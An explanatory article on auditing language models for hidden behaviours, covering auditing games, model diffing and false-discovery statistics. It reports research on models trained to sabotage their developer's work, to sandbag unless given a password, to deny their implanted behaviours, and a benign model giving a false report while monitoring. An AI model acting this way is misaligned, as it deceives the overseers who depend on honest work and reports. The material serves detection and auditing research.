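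Anthropic's study of the model that put chocolate into recipes was an early auditing game. Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate the model, and three discovered its concealed aim. Because the model did have such an aim, the game could measure how often investigators miss one, but not how often they wrongly suspect an ordinary model. Measuring false suspicion requires including benign models, which have no implanted behaviour.

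An ordinary audit can't supply either figure. If a tester fails to confirm a lead, the lead may have been false, or the tester may have looked in the wrong place. In an auditing game, someone knows the right answer and can count the false leads.

### Tools that produce false leads

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models for such games. They trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to show one of fourteen behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

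The investigator was an AI agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose its questions and tools. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten predictions of the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent sixteen times on every model with every tool, or 896 times per tool.

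The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, but in only 22.3% with a tool called honesty steering. Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers measured how these differ between an honest reply and a deceptive one, then added the difference while the model wrote to make it more candid. But the steered models often confessed to misconduct they had not committed. The agent saw the steered answer beside the normal one, noticed that they differed and spent its time on the false confessions.

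Seeing two answers side by side is unlikely to have caused the drop by itself. A second steering tool also showed answers side by side but used a different adjustment, based on prompts that had drawn confessions from models. With that tool, the agent did better than with chat alone on eight of the fourteen behaviours.

A tool can also mislead by drawing attention to the wrong subject. Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic, held long conversations with each model, and the agent could read summaries of the fifty most worrying or bizarre conversations. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without Petri. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Agents with Petri identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without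 it, but identified the withholding of information to protect animals in 37, compared with 60 without it. Across all behaviours, the success rate fell to 30.9% with Petri.

These success rates do not measure how often the agent was wrong. A run counts as a success if any of its ten predictions is right, so the other nine cost nothing. If each prediction had an independent 4.3% chance of being right, 35.5% of runs would still succeed:

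1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁰ ≈ 0.355

An agent with this score could therefore be wrong in more than 95% of its predictions. The real share is hard to infer, partly because the agent had to name ten behaviours even if it was confident of only one. All 56 models had an implanted behaviour, and the agent could not answer "nothing found", so the main results don't measure how often it would report an implanted behaviour in an unaltered Llama model.

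Some of the predictions scored as wrong may also have been true. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the habits that Llama had before fine-tuning, so an agent could correctly report one of these and still fail. In an audit of fine-tuning, that agent would have mistaken a base-rate preference for a hidden bias. The benchmark's scoring does not distinguish this mistake from an invented habit.

The chat-only agent found the behaviour of one version of the model that argues against AI regulation in only one of sixteen runs. A tester who kept only the findings that recurred in most runs would have discarded this correct answer. With two of the better tools, the agent found the same behaviour in fifteen of sixteen runs, so the finding was rare more because of the search method than because of the model.

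### One misleading report and two overlooked saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal knowledge of the company. The saboteurs sometimes deleted data or broke code when working on Anthropic's projects. The researchers also used two benign models: the starting version and a copy trained further on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

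Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

In one transcript, the starting version, which was one of the benign models, was assigned to monitor another system and gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman searched for other clear examples of sabotage by the benign models and found none. The model did give the false report, and a tester looking for a saboteur would have found it a striking lead. But the tester would have been wrong to infer from it that someone had trained the model to sabotage the company.

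The saboteurs presented the opposite problem, because Petri's written summary and average scores clearly identified only the one trained to do as much damage as possible. The summary did not flag the other two, and their average misbehaviour scores were similar to those of the benign models. But individual transcripts contained plain evidence against both. In one, a model's written reasoning referred to its "actual hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. Petri had nearly always flagged such transcripts correctly when scoring them individually, and Bowman found them by reading those with the highest scores.

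An average can hide misbehaviour that occurs in only a few transcripts. Suppose an ordinary model has 2,100 transcripts with an average misbehaviour score of 2 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A saboteur behaves the same way except in 21 transcripts, where it scores 10 instead of 2. This raises its average to 2.08. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.06, so the increase isn't significant. Sorting the transcripts by score would still place all 21 at or near the top.

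In these two cases, an auditor who believed every alarming transcript would have wrongly flagged a benign model, and one who trusted only the averages would have missed two saboteurs, so neither rule works for single observations. The weight of an observation depends on how much more often a saboteur would produce it than a benign model would. That ratio multiplies the odds that the model is a saboteur, as in the earlier calculation for positive test results.

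Suppose saboteurs leave a small flaw in 30% of their answers and benign models do so in 20%. One flaw multiplies the odds that a model is a saboteur by 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. If saboteurs state an intention to do harm in 1% of transcripts and benign models in 0.01%, one such statement multiplies the odds by 100 and raises an even chance to 99%. These rates are invented, but the game had the same pattern. When Treutlein and colleagues checked the models on separate tasks, their graders reported some subtle flaws in the benign models' work but no blatant sabotage.

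Both benign models misbehaved significantly more often than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who used the released model as the reference would therefore have found all five models suspicious, although only three were saboteurs.

Five correct answers are encouraging but don't establish a low rate of false alarms. With no false alarms among two benign models, the true rate could still be as high as 78% (95% confidence). The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide and they sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances.

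### When benign models look suspicious

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, designed a harder test of false alarms. Sandbagging is when a model conceals its abilities during an evaluation. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The red team could give any model distractor behaviours, which were harmless oddities of style or language that had little effect on its scores but might make it look suspicious.

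A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could question the models, read transcripts, examine activations and compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be benign. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The team classified a model correctly if it gave a sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, or a benign model at most a 50% chance.

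| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test, with distractors | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with distractors | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with distractors | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, without distractors | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three benign models and recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit for release. The verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong evidence. The team correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging on the computer-security exercises, with 75% confidence, but was more confident (92%) that it was sandbagging on a general reasoning test, where it was not. In the second phase, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

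The blue team's most informative mistake concerned Yew, a copy of the same Llama 3.1 8B that the team was using as its reference, with extra layers that made it larger without changing its answers. Yew was in effect a null control, but the team gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging in both phases. Investigators were suspicious, for instance, when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. They had expected the models under test to be more capable than the reference, so they mistook ordinary weakness for concealment.

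An automated transcript reader made a similar error with Baobab, which answered 49.9% of a set of hard science questions correctly. The reader suggested that a score of "almost exactly 50%" might be calibrated to look neither weak nor strong. Since a low score would also suggest sandbagging, this explanation fits almost any score and can't distinguish a sandbagger from a benign model.

Much of the team's confidence in the first phase came from trying many system prompts and looking for unexpected improvements. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, had no obvious connection with the tasks. Benign models improved too, sometimes more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. The reference model's response was therefore a poor guide to what was normal for the others. There were also so many combinations of prompt, model and test that the team struggled to run each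 one often enough to rule out chance.

The blue team got better evidence by fine-tuning a model on a single correct solution to a test and measuring how much its score rose. Cedar improved strongly, so the team reversed its verdict. Later analysis showed that Oak would have improved by 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged, but the team had run out of time to train it. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions and the reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test, so an improvement alone did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

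The distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants a model to perform at its best, because the training removed the sandbagging from both models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still important, since sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. It adds that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

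This result does not show that real audits would flag every benign model, because the red team chose the distractors to cause false alarms. In an earlier trial game, with simpler models and no distractors on the benign ones, the blue team wrongly accused none of the three benign models. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the blue team exaggerated its estimates, because the rules rewarded confidence of 90% or more. But neither the distractors nor any training by the red team can explain the verdict on Yew.

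Altered models are also much more common in auditing games than an auditor would usually expect elsewhere. If an auditor detects 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, 93% of the flags are right in a game where three of five models are altered, but only about 16% are right when 2% of models are altered, as in the earlier example. An auditor who does well in a game could therefore still produce mostly false leads in practice.

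### Comparing a model with itself

Model diffing is the search for differences between two models. One method compared in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collects both models' answers to a fixed set of prompts and has a language model propose how they differ. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts instead, because a fixed set could miss rare differences. The agent has ten turns and can request up to five answers from each model per turn.

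The agent's instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical unless the evidence is significant at the 5% level. They also warn it about small samples and confirmation bias, and allow it to report that it found no difference. If each model answers one prompt five times, a feature that appears in all of one model's answers and none of the other's has a p-value of 0.8% by Fisher's exact test, which passes the threshold. But an agent that compares length, layout, tone and vocabulary at the same time is more likely to find such a split by chance than one that checks a single feature.

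To test these precautions, the researchers gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was a false positive. They describe the false positive rate as generally low and expect that further work could reduce it, for instance by having one agent propose a difference and another test it. The standard setup used fifty runs, each with a different starting prompt. Even if none of the fifty had produced a false positive, the true rate could have been as high as about 6%.

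This control is useful because it tests the whole procedure, including the choice of prompts and of which pattern to report. In the Lisbon example, the tester can put every question to the reference model twice, label the two batches as different models and run the usual analysis. If the analysis finds a difference between the batches in preference for Tallinn, that difference is a false lead. A tester needs 59 such comparisons without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

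Google DeepMind also tested whether the agent could find a real difference. The researchers gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction to behave in a certain way, such as replying in French, whenever the prompt met a condition, such as being under thirty words long. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition, so a lead can correctly describe what a model does but be wrong about when it does it.

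The researchers then compared this agent with a nearly identical one that could question only the altered model. They used subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, because the single-model agent had often noticed the more obvious ones. The agent with both models did better in almost every case. This is good evidence that a reference model helps with subtle changes, but the choice of tasks favoured the two-model agent, and its advantage would probably be smaller for more obvious changes.

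The reference model helped in one audit, in which the altered model indented Python code in its less usual style when the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent with access to both models noticed the indentation but not its link to animals. An agent with only the altered model reported that the model called all dogs and cats in its stories "Barnaby" and almost all vampires and chefs "Elias". This may well have been true, but it was not the change that the researchers had made. A naming habit like this can be a base-rate preference, but in a separate comparison it was a real difference between models. Gemini 3 Flash often named its heroes "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash used more varied names.

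An audit can find real differences between two models and still miss the hidden bias. In another test, the researchers compared Google's Gemma 2 9B with a version that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is a woman. The agent reported several differences, such as the altered model's shorter answers with less formatting, and those the researchers checked seemed to be real. The agent did not report the assumption about the user's gender.

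Google DeepMind blames the altered model more than the agent, because training had changed much more than the intended behaviour. A commenter on the post noted that the training examples were written in a style unlike the original model's, and suggested giving the original model a hidden instruction that the user is a woman, then fine-tuning it on its own replies. The altered model would then keep more of the original's style, and an agent comparing the two would find fewer differences unrelated to gender.

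## Checking a lead step by step

A tester who searches a batch of answers for differences, then tests the most striking one on the same batch, will often confirm a pattern that arose by chance. Held-out validation avoids this by having the tester form a hypothesis from one set of answers, write it down, and test it on answers not used to form it.

### Separating the proposal from the test

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this separation in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their system sends the same prompts, grouped by subject, to a model before and after a change. For each group, one language model reads about twenty pairs of replies and describes how the two versions differ. A second language model then reads this description and one held-out reply at a time, without being told which version wrote the reply.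 It scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the original version.

If the description is right, the original version's replies should tend to get higher scores than the altered version's. The Mann–Whitney test checks this by comparing every score from one version with every score from the other. Suppose the original's replies score 80, 60 and 55, and the altered version's score 70, 40 and 30. The original's score is higher in seven of the nine comparisons, a share of 0.78. This share is the AUC, and it would average 0.5 if the description were useless.

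To check the system, the researchers told one of two identical Gemini models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist or a music lover. They tried 36 personas four times each, using only prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the right persona. But although 34.6 of 35 hypotheses passed the test on average, only about 65% of the prompt groups produced one that matched the persona. A hypothesis can therefore help tell two models apart and still describe the difference poorly.

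Pope and colleagues then examined three real changes to Llama models: training on another model's written reasoning, editing ten facts, and training to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Personality statements (135 hypotheses) | Unfinished sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
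| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one edit had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to a question. A tester probably wouldn't have thought to check for that.

The researchers take the zero in the bottom row as evidence that their system does not invent differences. This is reasonable, but the system could also have missed small ones. With 400 scores per hypothesis, a single real difference among 135 would have needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass. The hypotheses that passed on unfinished sentences averaged 0.59, so a single difference of that size would probably have failed on the personality statements.

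The result also depends on which model does the scoring. For the edited model, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with the usual scorer, but only 14 and 17 passed with two other scorers.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on ten results

If none of 135 hypotheses were true, about seven would still pass at the 5% level. Pope and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. The tester sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

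p(i) ≤ (i/M) × q

where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The tester then reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Suppose the tester in the Lisbon example had asked ten questions, and the nine-to-one split for Tallinn, with its p-value of 0.021, ranked fourth. With q at 0.05, the invented results might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below threshold? |
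|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 (Tallinn) | 0.021 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.050 | no |

The fifth p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the tester reports five results, including Tallinn, which misses its own threshold. The tester would report six results without correction and only two with Bonferroni. If the fifth p-value had been 0.026, Benjamini–Hochberg would also have given only two.

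The procedure works because even if all ten hypotheses were false, an average of 0.25 would pass a threshold of 0.025, which is 5% of the five reported. The 5% is an average over many audits, so any one list can contain more false results. The standard guarantee also requires that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

### Searches that change direction

Benjamini–Hochberg needs a complete list of tests, each with one final p-value. In an audit, a tester usually gives promising questions more draws, drops unpromising ones and thinks of new ones along the way. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this kind of search.

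They first measured how often five existing automated methods go wrong. The methods looked for patterns such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes, or an image model drawing mostly right-handed people in certain scenes. The simplest was to ask the model to describe its own behaviour. The most elaborate used an investigator agent, like the one in AuditBench, that chose new questions after reading a log of earlier answers. None of the methods ran a statistical test before reporting a pattern.

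Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's behaviours to check reported patterns against, so the researchers tested each pattern again with 100 fresh queries. If a pattern is absent, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About half of the false patterns should have p-values above 0.5, so doubling the number of patterns above 0.5 estimates how many are false. If three of ten patterns are above 0.5, about six are probably false.

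By this measure, the average false discovery rate on the text tasks ranged from 27% for the investigator agent to 93% for self-description. On the image tasks, the average rates for the five methods were between 51% and 67%.

To control these errors, Madras and colleagues use e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It resembles the money a gambler would have after betting one dollar that an effect exists. They convert p-values with the formula

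E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. Unlike p-values, e-values from successive batches can simply be multiplied, so three such batches give 125. If there is no effect, the running product has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks at it.

The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, eBH, reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

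k-th largest e-value ≥ K/(k × α)

K is the number of hypotheses and α is the target false discovery rate. With ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 100, while two findings need at least 50 each. The tester has to fix K in advance, so someone who allows for thirty hypotheses but tests only ten still needs an e-value of at least 300 for a single finding.

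The researchers' own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. In each round, an agent chooses a new or earlier hypothesis, sends a batch of queries, and multiplies the hypothesis's e-value by the result. It fixes the statistical test for each hypothesis before sending the first query. When the budget runs out, eBH selects the findings. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

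1. The agent stops testing a hypothesis at limits set in advance. In the main experiments, these were an e-value of 50 or three batches.
2. When choosing what to test next, the agent sees only the broad range that each e-value falls in, and none of the model's replies. Otherwise it could stop adding hypotheses as soon as one got lucky, and the number tested would depend on chance results.
3. The distribution of p-values in the absence of an effect is known.
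4. Each reply depends only on its own prompt, so the model does not change or remember earlier queries.

Under these assumptions,

false discovery rate ≤ α × E_A + K̄ × P_H

E_A is the highest average e-value for a false hypothesis that stays below the upper limit, taken over the permitted numbers of batches. P_H is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches that limit, and K̄ is the largest possible number of hypotheses. In one of the researchers' examples, α is 0.05, E_A is 0.75, P_H is 0.0026 and K̄ is 30, so the bound is about 12%. Accounting for the total budget lowers it to 6.8%. Choosing a smaller α for the final step can lower the guarantee to the target.

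The experiments used a bound calculated after each run, which holds only if no false hypothesis reached the upper limit. The estimated risk that one did averaged about 4% on the text tasks and 2% on the image tasks. In some runs, the agent could also see exact e-values and replies. The bound still applies in that case, but it can become too loose to be useful.

The table gives the average number of patterns each method reported per run, and how many of those passed the check with 100 fresh queries. The target false discovery rate was 10%.

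| Method | Text: reported | Text: confirmed | Images: reported | Images: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent alone | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Adaptive search, K fixed in advance | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive search, limit on each e-value | 8.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Adding eBH to the five existing methods reduced the number of confirmed patterns by 36% on average. DISCO confirmed more patterns on average than any of the five, even when they ran without eBH, but a simpler rule that reported any hypothesis with a high enough e-value did about as well. That rule does not guarantee that the false discovery rate stays within the target, and the rate exceeded the target in simulations where real patterns were rare. On one task, which tested when an image model reflects patterns correctly,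 DISCO confirmed about one pattern per run, while the investigator agent alone confirmed more than two.

These guarantees cover only errors due to chance. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts written differently from the agent's. Each of their tasks also involves only one model, so a base-rate preference would count as a true discovery.

### How often a difference appears and how reliable it is

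A confirmed difference may be too rare, too vague or too trivial to matter. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* proposes criteria for judging this. For the two main criteria, a judge model compares both models' replies to each of 500 held-out prompts and picks the one that shows the hypothesised behaviour more strongly, if either does. The replies appear in random order, and the judge isn't told which model the hypothesis refers to.

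frequency = prompts on which the judge picks a reply / all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which the judge picks the expected model / prompts on which it picks a reply

One test compared a model trained on risky financial advice with the original model. The hypothesis that the trained model gave harmful advice more often had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). The hypothesis that it wrote shorter replies had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%.

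Some earlier work combined the two measures into one score, which is equivalent to

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Shorter replies score 0.73 and harmful advice scores 0.034, so a tester who followed up only the highest scores would probably never investigate the harmful advice. It is better to report both numbers and weigh them against the possible harm.

Another criterion is the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the data that produced them. Three language models also rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is. A hypothesis such as "produces better responses" is too abstract to act on, while a claim about one punctuation mark is probably too narrow. These ratings are subjective, and the researchers trust them more for ranking hypotheses than as absolute scores.

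Some claims can be checked without a judge. When the system proposed that a preview version of Gemini used more tables than the stable version, the researchers counted the replies that contained a table. The share was 0.7% for the stable version and 13.9% for the preview, which is close to the 11.4% frequency calculated from the judge's decisions.

### The Tallinn lead resolved

The results in this and the next worked example are invented. The tester who saw Tallinn in nine of ten answers now takes 400 fresh draws from the fine-tuned model, half with Tallinn listed first and half with it listed second. Reversing the order requires no extra draws. The tester then repeats the test on the reference model.

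| Model | Tallinn listed second | Tallinn listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 82% (164 of 200) | 58% (116 of 200) | 70% |
| Reference | 80% (160 of 200) | 54% (108 of 200) | 67% |

With the formulas for flip pairs given earlier, the fine-tuned model's leaning towards Tallinn is

z = 0.82 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.40

and the pull of second place is

b = 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24

For the reference model, z is 0.34 and b is 0.26. Both models lean towards Tallinn, and both favour whichever city comes second.

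These figures roughly account for the original 90%. An even split would give 50%. The leaning towards Tallinn adds 20 points (half of z) and second place adds 12 (half of b), which makes 82%. The remaining 8 points were probably luck in the first ten draws. Of the 20 points from the leaning, 17 are also present in the reference model.

This leaves only three points that fine-tuning might have added. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −3 to +9 points, so the test gives no evidence of a leaning specific to the fine-tuned model. The nine-to-one split came mainly from a base-rate preference and a position bias.

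If the tester decided beforehand that only a difference of 10 points or more would matter, they can close the lead for this wording. The interval does not rule out a smaller effect of fine-tuning, so if 5 points would matter, the question is still open. The tester would need about 1,250 draws from each model to detect a difference that small with 80% power.

### A lead that survives

During the same audit, the tester notices that the fine-tuned model often recommends a payroll company called Kelmar over a rival. The tester samples new answers, and the model still favours Kelmar whichever company is listed first. The tester then writes twenty wordings of the question and asks each model every wording forty times, twenty times in each order.

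The fine-tuned model chooses Kelmar in 75% of its answers and the reference model in 44%. The average difference over the twenty wordings is 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.14. With the wording as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval is

0.31 ± 2.09 × 0.14/√20 = 0.24 to 0.38

The difference is almost ten times its standard error, so it would remain significant after correcting for all the questions the tester has tried. It also does not come from a few unusual phrases. With forty draws per model, sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the wordings probably differ only modestly.

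The tester next adds a third answer, "no clear difference", and takes 200 draws from each model.

| Model | Kelmar | Rival | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 52% | 8% | 40% |
| Reference | 9% | 10% | 81% |

When "no preference" is an allowed answer, the reference model shows little preference. The fine-tuned model still favours Kelmar, so a weak tie-breaker is unlikely to explain its preference.

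The last test uses 100 requests like those customers make, such as a budget for the first year or a list of services a new company needs. None names a supplier, so no list of options can influence the answer. A separate language model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, records whether the answer recommends Kelmar. The fine-tuned model alone recommends Kelmar on 28 requests, the reference model alone on three, both on six and neither on 63.

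The fine-tuned model recommends Kelmar in 34% of its texts and the reference model in 9%, a difference of 25 points (95% interval about 15 to 35). McNemar's test, which uses only the 31 requests on which the models differed, gives a p-value of about five in a million. The tester also reads a sample of the texts to check that the second model classified them correctly.

Finally, the tester asks the fine-tuned model in fifty new conversations whether it favours any payroll company. The answer is no in 49 of them. The leaning has now proved systematic, specific to this model and undisclosed, so it meets the definition of a hidden bias. The tests don't show how the bias arose. Someone may have planted it, or the training data may have contained many comments from satisfied Kelmar customers. To find out, the developer could search the data for documents that mention Kelmar and train another copy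 without them.

### What each check can and cannot rule out

| Check | Error it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | A lucky first count | Effects of order and wording, and preferences that other models share |
| Swapped order | A pull towards one position that looks like a preference | Effects of wording, shared preferences, and a position lock that hides a real preference |
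| Tie option | A weak tie-breaker that looks like a strong preference | Shared preferences, and real preferences hidden behind a habit of answering "equal" |
| Rewording | A result that depends on one phrase | Shared preferences, and biases with a narrow trigger, which the average can hide |
| Reference model | Base-rate preferences, and format effects of equal size in both models | Format effects that fine-tuning changed, and harm from preferences that both models share |
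| Free text | Effects of answer labels and a fixed list of answers | Shared preferences, mistakes in classifying the texts, and any effect of the order in which the prompt names the options |

The best order depends mostly on how much work each check takes. Reading the raw replies comes first, because it takes minutes and can reveal that a program miscounted them. Fresh draws and swapped order belong in the same test. Comparison with the reference model should usually come next, because base-rate preferences are common and the comparison can rule out a lead before anyone writes new wordings. It ruled out the Tallinn lead after 800 draws. Rewording, ties and free text take more work, so the tester can save them for leads where the models' results differ.

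An employer checking whether a hiring tool is fair should instead start with the tool's real prompts and answer format, because a preference can make the tool unfair even if other models share it.

### Dividing a fixed number of draws

A tester with a fixed budget can examine many hypotheses briefly or a few thoroughly. Pope and colleagues give an approximation for the smallest AUC that would be significant with N scores:

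smallest AUC = 0.5 + c/√(3N)

For a single one-sided test at the 5% level, c is 1.64. With more hypotheses, c rises because the threshold for the first finding is stricter. A budget of 6,000 scores could be divided in these ways:

| Hypotheses | Scores for each | Smallest AUC for a first finding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 400 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 120 | 0.66 |
| 150 | 40 | 0.81 |

Most of the lost sensitivity comes from having fewer scores per hypothesis. Going from 15 hypotheses to 150 raises c by only about a quarter, but cutting the scores for each hypothesis to a tenth more than triples the smallest detectable gap. These thresholds are somewhat pessimistic, because Benjamini–Hochberg becomes less strict when several hypotheses are true.

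Testing in two stages is often better than dividing the draws equally among the questions. With 4,000 draws and forty questions, an equal split gives fifty draws from each model per question, enough to detect a difference of about 28 percentage points with 80% power. The tester could instead use 800 draws for a first look, with ten from each model per question, and the other 3,200 for the four strongest leads. Each lead would then get 400 draws from each model, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

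The second stage must exclude the draws from the first look. Benjamini–Hochberg then only has to correct for the four leads, because the new draws did not influence which leads the tester chose. Madras and colleagues likewise reserved half of the queries for testing when they added eBH to the existing methods.

The first look may discard a real bias. If the tester questions only the fine-tuned model, the four most lopsided results may all be base-rate preferences, while a bias that moved one option's share of the answers from 20% to 50% would look like no preference. Giving each model ten of the twenty draws avoids this problem but makes the ranking much noisier. A tester who already suspects certain subjects should reserve some draws for them, whatever the first look shows.

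In the second stage, the draws for each lead should cover many wordings, because extra draws on one wording soon add little. The Tallinn test used only one wording because its first aim was to find out whether the models differed on that particular question.

### When a failed replication leaves a lead open

A replication fails to confirm a lead if its result is compatible with no effect, but this is a reason to close the lead only if the result also rules out every effect large enough to matter. A second set of ten draws from each model could rarely do this, while the 800 draws in the Tallinn test ruled out differences of 10 points or more.

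The new prompts must also give the behaviour a chance to appear. Both methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* missed the hidden assumption in a Gemma model trained to treat its user as a woman, and Google DeepMind's agent had missed it too. When the researchers rechecked their 1,000 prompts, they found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the prompts were suited to revealing it, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. Sampling more responses to the same prompts would have done little to reveal it, so a tester who suspects such an assumption should write prompts in which the user's gender would affect the answer.

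Rare behaviour needs a larger replication even when the prompts are suitable. The difference in harmful advice, for instance, appeared on 3.4% of prompts, so a replication would need 87 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Pope and colleagues similarly warn that their system examines typical replies and may miss rare failures.

A lead should also stay open if the developer has updated the model since the first result, or if the tester has switched to software with a different system prompt. The tester should repeat the original conditions as closely as possible before deciding whether to close it.

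A lead is worth pursuing for longer when the behaviour could do more harm. If a well-designed test finds nothing, the tester can reasonably drop a possible preference for one city, but should search for whatever triggered a clear case of sabotage. The tester should again fix the number of further draws in advance. If the behaviour doesn't reappear in those draws, the report can list the lead as unconfirmed and state the largest effect still consistent with them.
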